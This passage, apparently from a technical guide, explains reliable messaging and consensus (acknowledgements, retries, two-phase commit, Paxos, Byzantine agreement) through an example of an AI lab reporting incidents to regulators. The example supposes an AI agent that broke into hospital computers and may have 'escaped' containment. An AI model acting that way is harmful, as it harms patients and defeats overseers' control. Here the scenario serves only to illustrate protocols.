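With these payoffs, it does help to stop confirming. If L's computer sends a single notice and G's computer sends no confirmation, L can be 90 per cent sure that G has the notice. If L then publishes, and G publishes only if it receives the notice, L gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average and G takes no risk. The three-message exchange described earlier also works, because everyone knows which message is the last and its sender is 90 per cent sure that it arrived. The trouble comes from exchanges with no fixed end, because there is always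 another confirmation that could go missing.

The conclusion also assumes that each party reasons through the whole table and trusts the other to do the same. Real officials seldom reason that many steps ahead, and two who had seen twenty confirmations would probably publish. But changing the set-up does not necessarily remove the problem. *Faulty Communication* finds that it remains when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players, who meet publicly but never all at once.

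### High confidence instead of certainty

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced certainty with a minimum probability p. A party p-believes a fact if it gives that fact a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if both parties p-believe it, both p-believe that they both do, and so on, with each level including all the levels below it. When p is 1, this amounts to common knowledge.

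A shortcut for checking all these levels is to find a situation F such that, whenever F occurs, the fact is true and both parties believe with probability p that F is occurring. Oyama (2015) sets out the formal model in lecture slides. Each party has a number of possible types, and each type assigns probabilities to the other party's types. In the electronic mail game, a type is the number of messages on a party's screen.

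Suppose L sends one notice and gets no confirmation, and let F be the situation in which there is a fault and G has the notice. Whenever F occurs, G is certain of it and L gives it a probability of 0.9. The fault is then common 0.9-belief, which is above the two thirds required by the payoffs. In Rubinstein's version, no such F exists for p = 0.9. For example, let F be "both computers have sent at least five messages". If L's screen shows exactly five, L thinks it more likely than not that its fifth message got lost and that G's computer has sent only four. The same problem arises with any number higher than five.

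It matters that each level includes the ones below. A weaker condition is that L is confident that G is confident that L is confident, and so on, with each statement judged separately. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* (1996) calls this iterated p-belief, where p is the required confidence. It shows that iterated p-belief can hold almost always with p close to 1, while the fact is never common belief even with a required confidence just above one half. So a long list of what each side probably knows about the other is a poor test of whether they will act together.

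A third party can also create common p-belief. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. How rarely depends on the payoffs. Suppose a mediator sends L and G separate notices of the fault, and each notice has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost. Whoever receives one is then 90 per cent sure that the other has too. With the payoffs used here, publishing is then the better choice as long as the failure rate is below one third. L and G must still agree beforehand that a notice means "publish". Common p-belief makes it reasonable to follow that rule, but keeping quiet is also reasonable if each expects the other to do so.

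### Acting alone or waiting

How much confidence is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let q be the probability L gives to G's publishing on Friday, A the cost to L of publishing alone, and W the cost of waiting until the doubt is gone. L should go ahead if

(1 − q) × A < W.

If L has sent its proposal once and heard nothing, q is at most 0.47, so L should publish only if waiting would do more than about half as much harm as publishing alone. L should publish if intruders are already using the fault, because each day of delay may harm customers and a lone warning at worst confuses the people who telephone G. If nobody outside has noticed the fault and no repair exists, L should wait even when q is 0.9 or higher, because a lone warning could help intruders find the fault.

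For an ordinary report, resending is much safer than waiting, since resending creates at most a duplicate that a clerk has to recognise, while waiting may mean a missed deadline. In a joint pause, L can limit A by stopping for one week and extending the pause only if it hears from M.

A receipt is worth waiting for only if its absence would change what L does. If L means to publish on Friday regardless, G's answer cannot affect that decision, though a missing answer is still a good reason to resend the proposal. Van der Grijn (2004) estimates the generals' chances under several strategies in a student paper, *(Im)possibility of a Coordinated Attack*, and likewise finds that asking for a receipt matters under only some of them.

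Doubt about whether both sides hold the same record is also harmless while nobody acts on the record. Halpern and Moses give the example of a database with copies at several sites, which record a new transaction at slightly different times. Anyone who relies on them during that short gap may make a mistake, but the copies match once every site has recorded the transaction. L and G could treat version 2 of report 17 in the same way. If delivery reliably takes less than a day, they can agree that a correction takes effect two days after its date, so that both have it before either is supposed to use it.

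## Acknowledgements, retries and duplicate reports

Filing a report requires only resending and acknowledging, but either can cause problems if done carelessly. If L resends report 17 under a new number, G will open a second case. If G acknowledges the report before saving it and G's computer then crashes, L will stop resending a report that G has lost. The following routine avoids both mistakes.

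L does this for each new report and each correction:

1. Save the record with an identifier, a version number, a date and a hash.
2. Send it and start a timer.
3. If an acknowledgement with the same identifier, version and hash arrives, save the acknowledgement and stop.
4. If the timer runs out first, send the same record again, unchanged, and restart the timer.

G does this for each copy that arrives:

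1. Calculate the hash of the copy and compare it with the hash that L sent. If they differ, ask for another copy.
2. Look up the identifier and version. If they are new, save the record. If G already has them with the same hash, save nothing. If G has them with a different hash, keep both texts and ask L which is right.
3. Once the record is safely stored, send an acknowledgement with its identifier, its version and the hash of the stored copy.

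G acknowledges duplicates too, since L may have resent the report only because the first acknowledgement never arrived. If G didn't reply to the duplicate, L would keep sending it. The version and hash in the acknowledgement keep L from mistaking a late reply to version 1 for confirmation of a version 2 that was lost.

### Four runs of report 17

Suppose L's timer runs for one day.

| Run | What happens | What L knows at the end | What G knows at the end |
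|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | The report arrives, G stores it, and the acknowledgement arrives | G has version 1 | It has version 1, but not whether L has the acknowledgement |
| Report lost | The first copy disappears. L resends after a day, and G stores and acknowledges the second copy | G has version 1, but not which message got lost | The same as with no loss |
| Acknowledgement lost | G stores the first copy, but its reply disappears. L resends, and G recognises the duplicate and replies again | The same as when the report gets lost | L had no acknowledgement when it resent. G cannot tell whether L has one now |
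| Acknowledgement delayed | G stores the first copy, but its reply takes two days. L resends after one day, and G replies again | G has version 1. If a second reply comes, L ignores it | The same as when the acknowledgement gets lost |

In every run, G ends up with one stored copy of version 1, and L knows that G has it. Neither party can fully reconstruct what the channel did, but they don't need to.

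G can infer from L's silence that its acknowledgement probably arrived. If one message in ten is lost, G starts out 90 per cent sure that the acknowledgement arrived. If it was lost, L will resend its report after a day, and G has a one in ten chance of missing that copy. So if just over a day passes without another copy, G can be about 99 per cent sure, and after another day without one, about 99.9 per cent sure. This works only if L is still running and follows the routine.

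### How often to resend

If each direction independently loses one message in ten, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.81, and L needs 1/0.81, or about 1.23, attempts on average. For 100 reports, L sends about 123 copies, of which 111 arrive, so G has to recognise about 11 duplicates. A timer that is too short adds more duplicates, because L resends while a slow acknowledgement is still on its way. Discarding duplicates takes G almost no work, so L should set the timer too short rather than too long, especially near a deadline.

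Several unanswered attempts in a row are harder to interpret. The next table gives the chance that G has the report after a given number of unanswered attempts, first assuming only independent losses, then adding a 1 per cent chance that the address is dead.

| Unanswered attempts | G has the report, independent losses only | G has the report, address possibly dead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 45% |
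| 2 | 72% | 56% |
| 3 | 85% | 35% |
| 4 | 92% | 11% |

If losses are independent, each further copy makes it more likely that at least one arrived and only the replies were lost. But four failures in a row are so unusual on a working channel that a dead address soon becomes the more likely explanation, even if L only slightly suspected one beforehand. After three unanswered attempts, the probability that the address is dead is about 60 per cent. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives a similar rule of thumb for copying files between computers: two or more failures of the same transfer probably mean that something needs repair. L should therefore stop relying on the timer after two or three attempts and try another route, such as the telephone.

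There is also a theoretical reason for such a rule. If G has closed for good, no acknowledgement will come, and L will resend forever. Aguilera, Chen and Toueg (1997) proved that when parties can crash and links can lose messages, no procedure can both communicate reliably and eventually stop sending unless it has some way to detect failures. They propose a detector called heartbeat. Each party regularly sends a message to show that it is still running, and a sender resends only after receiving a new one from the other party. If G stops for good, its heartbeat messages stop, and L stops resending. The detector needs no timeouts, so nobody has to guess how long a slow but working party might take.

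### At most once, at least once, effectively once

Engineers classify delivery by how many times the receiver may process a message. Under at-most-once delivery, G processes report 17 once or never. L can achieve this by sending a single copy, but the channel then loses one report in ten. Under at-least-once delivery, L resends until it gets an acknowledgement, and G may process the report several times. Under effectively-once delivery, L still resends, but the extra copies have no effect on G, as in the routine above.

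Storing version 1 of report 17 is idempotent, meaning that doing it five times has the same result as doing it once. Adding one to the month's incident count or paging the duty officer whenever a report arrives is not idempotent, so if G's software did these things, 11 duplicates in every 100 reports would inflate the count and cause unnecessary pages. G can avoid this by counting stored records instead of arrivals, and by having the software check whether it has already sent an alert for report 17 before sending one.

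Even a better network cannot recognise duplicates that its users create, as Saltzer and colleagues point out. It can suppress only those that arise inside it. In their example, someone gets no response from a remote computer and logs in again, and the network treats the two logins as different messages. Similarly, if an employee of L sees no confirmation and fills in G's web form again, software cannot identify the second report as a duplicate unless the form has a field for L's own identifier. L should therefore choose its own identifier before the first attempt and use it for every copy.

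SWALLOW, an experimental storage system that Saltzer and colleagues describe, detects duplicate writes in the same way, by an object's identifier and version. Version numbers also help when messages arrive out of order. If version 2 of report 17 arrives on Monday and a delayed copy of version 1 arrives on Tuesday, G files version 1 as the older text and keeps version 2 as the current one.

L must never reuse a report number. The textbook chapter *Data Link Protocols* begins with Stenning's protocol, in which the sender attaches a whole number to each message and the numbers grow without limit. *The Data Link Layer* (Lynch, Mansour and Fekete, 1988) proves that some such growth is unavoidable if the channel can deliver messages in any order, because an old message could otherwise pass for a new one. If L restarts its numbering every January, a delayed copy of last year's report 17 could be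 mistaken for this year's unless the number includes the year.

### What a network connection settles

The computers at L and G already run a routine much like this one. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries email and much of the traffic on the web, numbers the data it sends, acknowledges what arrives and resends what does not. Eddy (2022), in *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, sets out the current standard. Before any data moves, the two computers open a connection with an exchange of three messages, the three-way handshake:

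1. L's computer sends the number from which it will start counting, say 5,000.
2. G's computer confirms by naming 5,001 as the next number it expects, and sends its own starting number, say 9,000.
3. L's computer confirms by naming 9,001.

Once the handshake is complete, each computer has the other's starting number and has received a response to a number it chose for this connection. This guards against delayed messages from earlier connections. If an old opening message reaches G's computer, G's computer answers with a new number, and L's computer rejects the answer because it has no such connection open.

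L's computer cannot detect whether its final confirmation arrived, but it starts sending data anyway. Each data packet repeats the confirmation, so any packet that arrives can replace the original if it was lost. If nothing gets through, G's computer repeats its own message. The two generals cannot proceed like this, because losing their last message means that one attacks alone, while here it causes only a short delay. When a connection closes, the last acknowledgement may also be lost, so the computer that sent it keeps a record of the connection for a while in case the other repeats its closing message.

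Lampson (1995), in *Understanding Network Connections*, treats opening a connection as equivalent to at-most-once delivery, and warns that it is hard to understand why the usual protocols work. That guarantee ends when the connection does. Suppose L's employee uploads report 17 to G's portal and the connection breaks before the confirmation page appears. TCP may have delivered everything, or all but the last part. An acknowledgement for the last part shows only that G's computer received the data. The portal's software may not have read or saved it yet. If the employee uploads the report again, the computers open a new connection with new sequence numbers, and TCP treats the upload as new data.

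With email, there is usually no direct connection between L and G. L's mail server passes the message to another server, which stores it and opens its own connection to the next. Even if every connection works perfectly, a server in between can lose or damage the stored message.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a case like this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Computers called gateways passed data between several local networks and checked it after each hop, so programmers assumed it was safe. But nothing protected the data while a gateway copied it from one part of its memory to another. One faulty gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes about once per million bytes, and over time it corrupted part of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files with old listings and correct them by hand.

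### When a computer forgets

The routine also assumes that L and G remember what they have sent and received. In 1993, Fekete, Lynch, Mansour and Spinelli published a proof in the Journal of the ACM that reliable communication is impossible over a channel that loses messages if the computers at each end can crash and lose their memory. Lynch and colleagues had proved a version of this result in 1988, and Spinelli had independently reached a very similar one.

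A restarted computer can mistake old messages for new ones even if it begins with a fresh handshake, as Varghese and Jayaram explain in *The Fault Span of Crash Failures*. Suppose L restarts after a crash while the channel still contains G's earlier replies. L sends a handshake, which is lost, but an old reply to an earlier handshake arrives. L then sends its first report, which is also lost, but an old acknowledgement arrives, and L wrongly concludes that G has the report.

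Producing all the necessary replies takes an unlucky series of crashes. Suppose one old reply is in the channel. L restarts, sends its handshake, receives the old reply and sends its next message. G has restarted too, so it takes both messages for the start of a normal exchange and answers both. The channel now contains two old replies. If L and G crash again, the same steps produce three, and so on until the channel contains G's side of a complete exchange. Few offices will ever be that unlucky, but the proof shows that no handshake can rule out such a series.

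A hash in the acknowledgement protects L from a leftover reply about a different report. It does not help if G acknowledges report 17 and then forgets it. G can prevent that by writing the report to durable storage, such as a disk with a backup, before it acknowledges. The order matters because G may crash between the two steps:

- If G acknowledges first, L has its acknowledgement, stops sending and never learns that G lost the report.
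- If G stores first, L gets no acknowledgement and resends. G finds the report on its disk, recognises the duplicate and acknowledges it.

L also needs durable storage. If it crashes after sending a report and loses the identifier, its staff may file the incident again under a new one.

The durable store must include the list of reports that G has already processed. Otherwise, when a copy of report 17 arrives after a restart, G can't tell whether it has already processed the report, and risks either processing it twice or losing it. In *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment*, Lampson considers it burdensome to deliver every message exactly once and acknowledge it despite crashes, because this always requires some change to storage that survives them. This was a serious problem in 1993 for network equipment, much of which had no disk, but the burden is negligible for a regulator that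 receives a few reports a day.

Varghese and Jayaram describe two ways to manage without such storage. A restarted computer can wait until every old message must have expired, which is slow on a large network and impractical for email that may sit on a server for days. The computer can instead pick a random number for each restart and ignore replies that do not contain it, which works with high probability if the numbers are truly random. Lynch and colleagues also mention protocols for a single link that need only one bit of memory that survives a crash.

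### What a receipt is evidence of

A regulator that stores every report before acknowledging it may still leave some unread. Saltzer and colleagues' end-to-end argument concerns this gap between delivery and use. They argue that only the programs at the two ends of a communication system can fully and correctly provide a function such as reliable transfer, because only those programs have the information about what the transfer is for. Measures within the network can save time, but the programs at the ends still have to do their own check.

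Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The disk, software, memory or network may introduce an error, and either computer may crash halfway. They have the receiving program read the finished file back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a simpler relative of a hash) and return it for comparison, instead of guarding every step. Any mismatch, whatever its cause, leads to another attempt. For the same reason, G's acknowledgement contains the hash of its stored copy. Repeating the hash from L's message would not show what G had saved.

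The argument also applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message. This packet helped to control congestion but was of little use to programs, because it didn't show whether the other computer had acted on the message. Saltzer and colleagues write that the acknowledgement one really wants is "I did it", or "I didn't", and that only the receiving program can send it.

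The final recipient of an incident report is a person who can act on it. The report passes through several stages between the mail server and that person, and L can get a receipt from each stage.

| Receipt | Typical form | What L can conclude | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server accepted | An automatic reply or a confirmation page | Something from L reached G's system | The file may be damaged, and nobody may open it |
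| Case registered | A case number with L's identifier, version and hash | G has stored this version and can find it again | The case may wait in a queue |
| Person read it | A reply from a named official | Somebody at G has opened the report | The official may have skimmed it |
| Content understood | The official's own summary, or questions that depend on the details | G and L have the same understanding of the points mentioned | The official may have no power to act |
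| Responsible office informed | A reply from the office that will handle the incident | People who can act know of the report | They may decide to do nothing |

An automatic reply shows that L's report arrived somewhere, but gives L no further reason to think that anyone will read it. The program replies just as promptly when nobody has opened the mailbox for a month, and it sends the same reply to an empty attachment. A missing reply can be more useful, because if G's server normally answers within a minute and does not do so today, L knows at once that it should check the address.

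A higher-level receipt often makes a lower-level one unnecessary. In SWALLOW, a computer that asks for a piece of data needs no acknowledgement, because receiving the data shows that the request arrived. The designers halved the number of messages by leaving delivery acknowledgements out. Likewise, if an investigator at G replies within the hour with sensible questions, L doesn't need a delivery notice. An exception is a telephone call to the responsible office, which may inform everyone who matters but still leave G without a registered case.

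The routine's timer should stop once G has registered the case, because G's software will discard any further copies as duplicates before an official sees them. If nobody has read the report after a day, L has to send something different, such as a question about the case, or telephone. Registration also gives L less assurance if the registry has no duty to pass the case on. Saltzer and colleagues mention an arrangement in which a computer that accepts a message also takes responsibility for seeing that the right program acts on it. In some cases the sender then needs no further acknowledgement, but it still needs one if the program may refuse or fail.

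### Separate acknowledgements at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put part of this ladder into practice. Companies send it drug applications, reports of side effects and much else through one electronic gateway, called ESG NextGen, which forwards each submission to one of the agency's specialised centres. The FDA's *Electronic Submission Gateway (ESG) NextGen Unified Submission Portal Guide for Industry Users* (2025) describes up to four acknowledgements:

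- **ACK1** reports whether the upload to the gateway succeeded. It can fail if a file contains a virus or some files are missing.
- **ACK2** reports whether the gateway passed the submission to the centre. It can fail if the submission is larger than the centre allows.
- **ACK3 and ACK4** contain the centre's own response.

ACK1 corresponds to the lowest rung, and ACK2 adds only that the file has been forwarded. According to the FDA's *Electronic Submissions Gateway Next Generation (ESG NextGen)*, the gateway does not open or review what it forwards. ACK3 is the first acknowledgement that can show the receiving centre has processed the file, though a person may not have read it. The FDA's *Submission Acknowledgements* states that for electronic drug applications most ACK3s go out automatically and staff process only a few by hand.

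Which acknowledgements a sender can receive depends on the type of submission. A report of harm from a medical device can receive all four. The Human Foods Program sends nothing beyond ACK2 for its adverse event reports. Reports to the agency's drug adverse event system get no ACK2, and the FDA warns that it generates no acknowledgement for a file with an invalid extension or the wrong encoding. A company that follows the basic routine would keep resending the faulty file without ever getting an acknowledgement. An explicit rejection would let it correct the file after the first attempt.

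Processing at the Center for Devices and Radiological Health slowed on the evening of Friday 27 March 2026 and did not recover until Monday morning, which delayed the gateway's acknowledgements (ACK3s) for device submissions, including adverse event reports. The FDA told companies to expect the ACK3s within 24 hours of the recovery and not to resubmit unless the centre asked them to.

The gateway assigns its own identifier, the Core ID, to each submission, so a second upload of the same file would presumably get a new Core ID and look like a separate submission. Unless the centre compares the contents, it would then have two reports of one injury, although resubmitting should have been harmless under the routine. Companies can ask about the first submission instead. The portal shows the date and time of each status change, and the FDA's *Electronic Submission Gateway (ESG) NextGen API Specification*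 describes how a company's software can check the status and fetch acknowledgements automatically. A status query is safe to repeat because it stores nothing, and it also recovers an acknowledgement lost in the email.

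## Keeping one record among several labs and regulators

Suppose report 17 describes an agent that broke into hospital computers in three countries. L has to notify three regulators, G, H and J, each with its own deadline, and may want to warn M, another lab whose models could fail in the same way. L can use the resend-and-acknowledge routine with each of them separately, but their copies of the report will not always match.

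Suppose L corrects the report and sends version 2 once to each regulator. G might receive version 2, while H still holds version 1 because its correction got lost, and J holds nothing because L wrote to an old address. The acknowledgements L has received confirm only that G has version 2 and that H once had version 1. G knows even less, since H and J reply only to L. If version 1 mentions 40 patients and version 2 mentions 400, officials at G and H may argue for some time before noticing they are reading different texts.

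Resending usually fixes this. If the channel loses one message in ten, sending each regulator two copies gives a 97 per cent chance that all three receive version 2, and sending three copies gives a 99.7 per cent chance, provided the addresses work. Cases are harder when the regulators want to do something that counts only if all of them take part.

### Two-phase commit

Suppose the three regulators want to issue a joint statement based on version 2. Each will publish it only if the other two also adopt it, but they need not publish at the same time. L offers to collect their answers.

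Databases have the same problem when one transfer of money changes accounts on several computers, since either all the changes must happen or none. The usual solution is two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe in detail. With L as coordinator, it works like this:

1. L sends the statement to G, H and J and asks whether each can adopt it.
2. A regulator that agrees saves the text and its consent in durable storage, then answers "prepared". A regulator that objects answers "no" and drops the statement.
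3. If all three answer "prepared", L saves the decision "commit". If anyone objects or takes too long, L saves "abort".
4. L sends its decision to all three, resending it as necessary, and each regulator publishes or drops the statement accordingly.

If no messages are lost, this takes nine messages, three for each regulator. A regulator may back out at any time before it answers "prepared". After that, it must neither publish nor withdraw until it learns L's decision. A lost "commit" therefore only delays a regulator's publication. The two generals cannot wait like this because they must decide within a limited time.

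But the wait may be long. Suppose all three regulators answer "prepared" on Monday and L's computers fail that evening, before any decision reaches G or H. The regulators can telephone each other, but this helps only in some cases.

| What G and H find out | What they can do |
|---|---|
| One of the three has received L's decision | Follow it |
| One of the three never answered "prepared" | Drop the statement, because L cannot have saved "commit" |
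| All three are prepared and none has heard from L | Wait, because L may have saved either decision and told others about it |
| G and H are prepared, and J does not answer the telephone | Wait, because J may have received "commit" and published |

G could take over as coordinator, but L may only be slow, in which case H might receive "abort" from G while J receives "commit" from L. Gray and Lamport knew of no published repair of this kind with a complete procedure and a proof. They point out that a classic textbook does not explain what a party should do when two coordinators claim to be in charge.

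Three-phase commit adds a step between the votes and the decision. L tells the regulators that everyone is prepared and waits for them to acknowledge this before saving "commit". According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), if L crashes before it has all these acknowledgements, the decision is always "abort", and once L has them, the decision is always "commit". A regulator that crashes later can no longer hold up L's decision. But the regulators still can't tell whether L has crashed or is just slow, and *The Computer System Trail* often favors keeping two phases and making each participant a group of computers that can survive a few failures.

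### Why a decision may never come

No cleverer procedure can remove the risk of waiting forever, if messages may take any length of time. Fischer and colleagues published the final version of their theorem about this in 1985. It applies to two or more parties under the following conditions:

- Each party starts with a 0 or a 1 and may settle on 0 or 1, after which it cannot change its mind.
- The parties are deterministic.
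- Every message to a working party arrives intact and exactly once, but after any delay and in any order.
- The parties have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell whether a silent party has stopped or is slow.
- At most one party stops, without warning.

A consensus protocol should ensure that no two parties settle on different values, that both values are possible outcomes, and that at least one party eventually settles in every run. According to the theorem, no protocol can ensure all three. A protocol that meets the first two conditions therefore can't guarantee that every working party will settle, since it can't guarantee that even one will.

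In the proof, a situation is the state of every party together with the messages still in transit. A situation is undecided if both outcomes remain possible, depending on which messages arrive when.

1. Some starting situation is undecided. Suppose that G, H and J settle on 0 if all start with 0, and on 1 if all start with 1. Change their starting values one at a time, from 000 to 100, 110 and 111. If every start fixed the outcome in advance, the outcome would have to flip somewhere, say between 100 and 110, where only H's value differs. But H may stop before it sends anything. G and J then see no difference between the two starts, so they settle on the same value in both.
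2. An undecided situation can stay undecided after any given message arrives. Otherwise there would be a point at which delivering message m immediately fixes the outcome as 0, while delivering another message first and then m fixes it as 1. If the two messages go to different parties, their order makes no difference to the resulting situation. If both go to H, suppose that H falls silent. G and J must settle without it, say on 0. H may only have been slow, however, and it can still receive the messages in the order that fixes the outcome as 1.
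3. Repeat this step forever, taking the parties in turn and delivering the oldest message for each. Every message arrives, but nobody ever settles.

No party stops in this endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow it, because a procedure that has to survive a crash cannot require a message from every party. Messages must arrive in a very unlucky order for such a run to occur, so the theorem does not mean that a typical decision takes forever. But Fischer and colleagues conclude that every commit protocol has a "window of vulnerability" in which one slow party can hold up the rest. In two-phase commit, a regulator can be held up in this way from the time it answers "prepared" until it learns L's decision.

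In the two generals problem, messages may get lost but neither general stops working. Here every message arrives, but a party may stop. If none could stop, G, H and J could wait for each other's starting values, however long that took, and all apply the same rule to them. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always finishes when some parties are dead from the beginning, provided that more than half are alive and none of those stops later. Consensus is also possible despite a crash if there are known limits on how long messages take and how slowly parties work.

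### Reaching a decision anyway

One way around the theorem is to assume that delays have some limit, even if nobody knows it. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, introduced this assumption. G can first guess that L's replies take at most one day, then allow more time after each false alarm. DISC (2007), the distributed computing conference that announced a prize for the paper, credits it with helping people see that a system can always avoid contradictory decisions and can make progress whenever conditions are stable.

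The parties can also escape deadlock by using randomness, since the theorem covers only deterministic parties. Suppose that three deadlocked regulators each toss a coin in each round and settle if all the coins agree, which happens one time in four. The probability that they are still deadlocked is 5.6 per cent after ten rounds and about 0.02 per cent after thirty. They could conceivably stay deadlocked forever, but the probability of that is zero.

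Most practical systems combine time limits with majority voting. In Paxos, described in *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001), a decision is final once a majority of the group has accepted it. Any two majorities share a member, so every later majority includes at least one member that accepted the decision.

With Paxos, G, H and J can keep the decision about the joint statement themselves, instead of leaving it in L's storage alone. All three still have to consent to the statement, but a record of the decision at two of them is enough. Whoever leads the procedure does this:

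1. The leader picks a new number, higher than any it knows of. It asks the regulators to promise to accept nothing with a lower number, and to report the highest-numbered proposal they have already accepted.
2. Once two regulators have answered, the leader proposes the decision from the highest-numbered proposal they reported. If they reported none, it may choose.
3. Each regulator accepts the proposal unless it has since promised to follow a higher number. The decision stands once two regulators have accepted the same proposal.

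As with acknowledgements, the regulators save their promises and acceptances before they reply.

Suppose L leads with proposal number 1, and G and H accept "commit" before L crashes. J takes over with number 2. Any two regulators that answer J include G or H, so J learns of "commit" and must propose it again. If only G had accepted "commit", J might hear only from H and itself, and could then propose "abort". This would be safe, because nobody could act on G's acceptance without a second one. If L now recovers and repeats proposal 1, H and J reject it, so two rival coordinators no longer produce two decisions.

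A group of 2F + 1 members can keep working if any F of them fail, so a group of three regulators can lose one and a group of five can lose two. Gray and Lamport show that two-phase commit is the special case F = 0, with one coordinator and no backup.

Paxos can still run forever without reaching a decision if two leaders keep overriding each other's proposals with higher-numbered ones. The usual remedy is to have one leader and replace it only after a time limit. Lamport notes that, because of the Fischer-Lynch-Paterson theorem, a reliable way of choosing the leader needs timeouts or randomness. A poor choice of leader delays the decision but cannot produce two conflicting decisions.

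Regulators could also use Paxos for a shared list of incidents, deciding one entry at a time. If a new leader finds entries 138 and 139 but nothing in 136 and 137, Lamport's method fills the gap with entries that have no effect, so that nobody has to wait for the missing ones. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, an algorithm designed for such lists. Raft produces a result equivalent to Paxos, but it separates choosing a leader from copying entries to make it easier to understand.

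### When one party lies

Paxos and Raft assume that everyone follows the procedure, but lab L might tell regulator G that its agent was "contained" and tell regulator H that it "escaped". For such cases, Lamport and colleagues require that all honest regulators use the same text and that, if L is honest, it is the text L sent.

With three parties and one possible liar, nobody can guarantee both:

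| Liar | L tells G | L tells H | H tells G that L said |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | "contained" | "contained" | "escaped" |
| L | "contained" | "escaped" | "escaped" |

When H is the liar, L is honest, so G has to use "contained". G sees the same thing in both rows, so it also uses "contained" when L is the liar. By the same reasoning with G and H exchanged, H uses "escaped". The two regulators therefore record opposite accounts when L lies, even though both are honest. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer to a rigorous proof elsewhere.

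Rough agreement is no easier to guarantee than exact agreement. L might tell G that the break-in began at one o'clock and tell H that it began at two. No procedure for the three can guarantee both that the honest regulators settle on times within ten minutes of each other and that, when L is honest, those times are within ten minutes of L's.

Without signatures, honest parties can be sure of agreeing despite f liars only if there are more than 3f parties in total, so one liar requires four parties and two require seven. With J as the fourth party, each regulator forwards the text it received from L to the other two, then uses whichever text appears at least twice among its three copies. If J lies, G still has the true text from both L and H. If L sends three different texts, every regulator has the same three, finds no majority and uses an agreed default, such as treating the report as missing.

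Signatures remove the need for J. Suppose L signs everything it sends. G and H forward their signed copies to each other, so each holds two texts signed by L, one reading "contained" and the other "escaped". H cannot have forged either, so G knows that L signed both, and the two regulators can prove it to a court. Lamport and colleagues extend the method to any number of liars by having each recipient add its own signature and pass the text on.

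Conflicting reports from L work as evidence only if L's signature covers each report's number, version and date as well as its text. Otherwise L can claim that "contained" was version 1 and "escaped" was a later correction. Signatures also cannot expose something that L told nobody.

If the regulators don't know a limit on message delays, signatures no longer reduce the number of parties needed for consensus, which is again more than 3f. But the two signed texts still prove the contradiction once someone compares them, even months later.

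### Whether incident reports need consensus

L and the regulators don't need all this for most reports. L is the only author of its numbered reports, so nobody else can dispute whether version 2 follows version 1. The regulators only have to receive the same series.

Research on digital money supports this view. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proved that a currency without a bank can stop people from spending the same money twice without consensus, as long as each account has a single owner. Many designers had assumed that consensus was necessary. The owner decides the order of its payments, and everyone else checks them. The method relies on a secure broadcast, in which any message that reaches one honest party also reaches the others, and all of them receive a given sender's messages in the same order. This broadcast works even when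 there is no limit on how long messages take to arrive. A dishonest owner may block its own account but nobody else's.

The same idea applies to incident reports, which are similar enough to payments. If L issued two different texts as version 2, such a broadcast would ensure that honest regulators either all accepted the same text or all accepted neither, and M's reports would be unaffected. For a few reports a week, the regulators can compare their signed copies instead, which is simpler.

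| What G and H find for report 17 | What they do |
|---|---|
| The same version and the same hash | Nothing |
| G has version 2 and H has version 1 | G forwards version 2, and H checks L's signature |
| G has the report and H has nothing | G forwards it |
| The same version but different hashes, both signed by L | Both keep the two texts and ask L to explain |

This finds a contradiction only after it has happened, and G may already have acted on the wrong text. That is often acceptable, because L is a known company that can be held responsible for what it signed. Public logs that nobody can change unnoticed make such comparisons easier.

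Consensus is needed again when a record has more than one author. Guerraoui and colleagues prove that managing an account with k owners is as hard as reaching consensus among k parties. For example, three owners might share an account containing 6 coins. Owner 1 tries to withdraw 5, owner 2 tries to withdraw 4 and owner 3 tries to withdraw 3. Only one can succeed, and everyone can identify the winner from the remaining balance of 1, 2 or 3. They can then all adopt the winner's proposal. Similarly, if L and M write a joint report and either may issue version 2, they have to agree on whose draft counts. Only the two authors need consensus, and the regulators receive the result.

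Even joint authors need consensus only when their changes conflict. *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh and Kuznetsov, 2022) lets owners of a shared account make payments in parallel as long as the balance covers them all. L and M could likewise add separate observations to a joint report in any order, and negotiate only over changes that contradict each other.

Regulators can ensure that two incidents never get the same number by drawing from separate sets, as Lamport's leaders do with proposal numbers. For example, G could use 1, 4, 7 and so on, H could use 2, 5, 8, and J could use 3, 6, 9. But one incident may still get two numbers if G and H both open a case. If the regulators always kept the lowest number, they would all eventually use the same one, although H could never be sure that a still lower number was not on its way from J. To settle the number for good, the regulators need consensus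 or a single office that issues all numbers.

If several regulators may draft a joint finding, they need consensus on the text. Otherwise each might sign a different draft and wait for the others, and no draft would get every regulator's signature. A simpler method is for one regulator to write the text and the others to accept or refuse it. A joint order needs every regulator's consent, so two-phase commit suits it, preferably with the decision stored by a majority instead of one coordinator.

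The easiest way to reach consensus, according to Lamport, is to let one party decide, but then no decisions can be made if that party fails. If the office that assigns incident numbers is closed for the weekend, the regulators can use provisional numbers until Monday. An order to switch off an agent that is still breaking into hospitals can't wait that long, so the majority method is worth the extra effort in that case. If the order has to take effect everywhere at the same hour, the regulators also need a guaranteed delivery time, as L and G do for their joint warning.

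## Proving later what was sent and received

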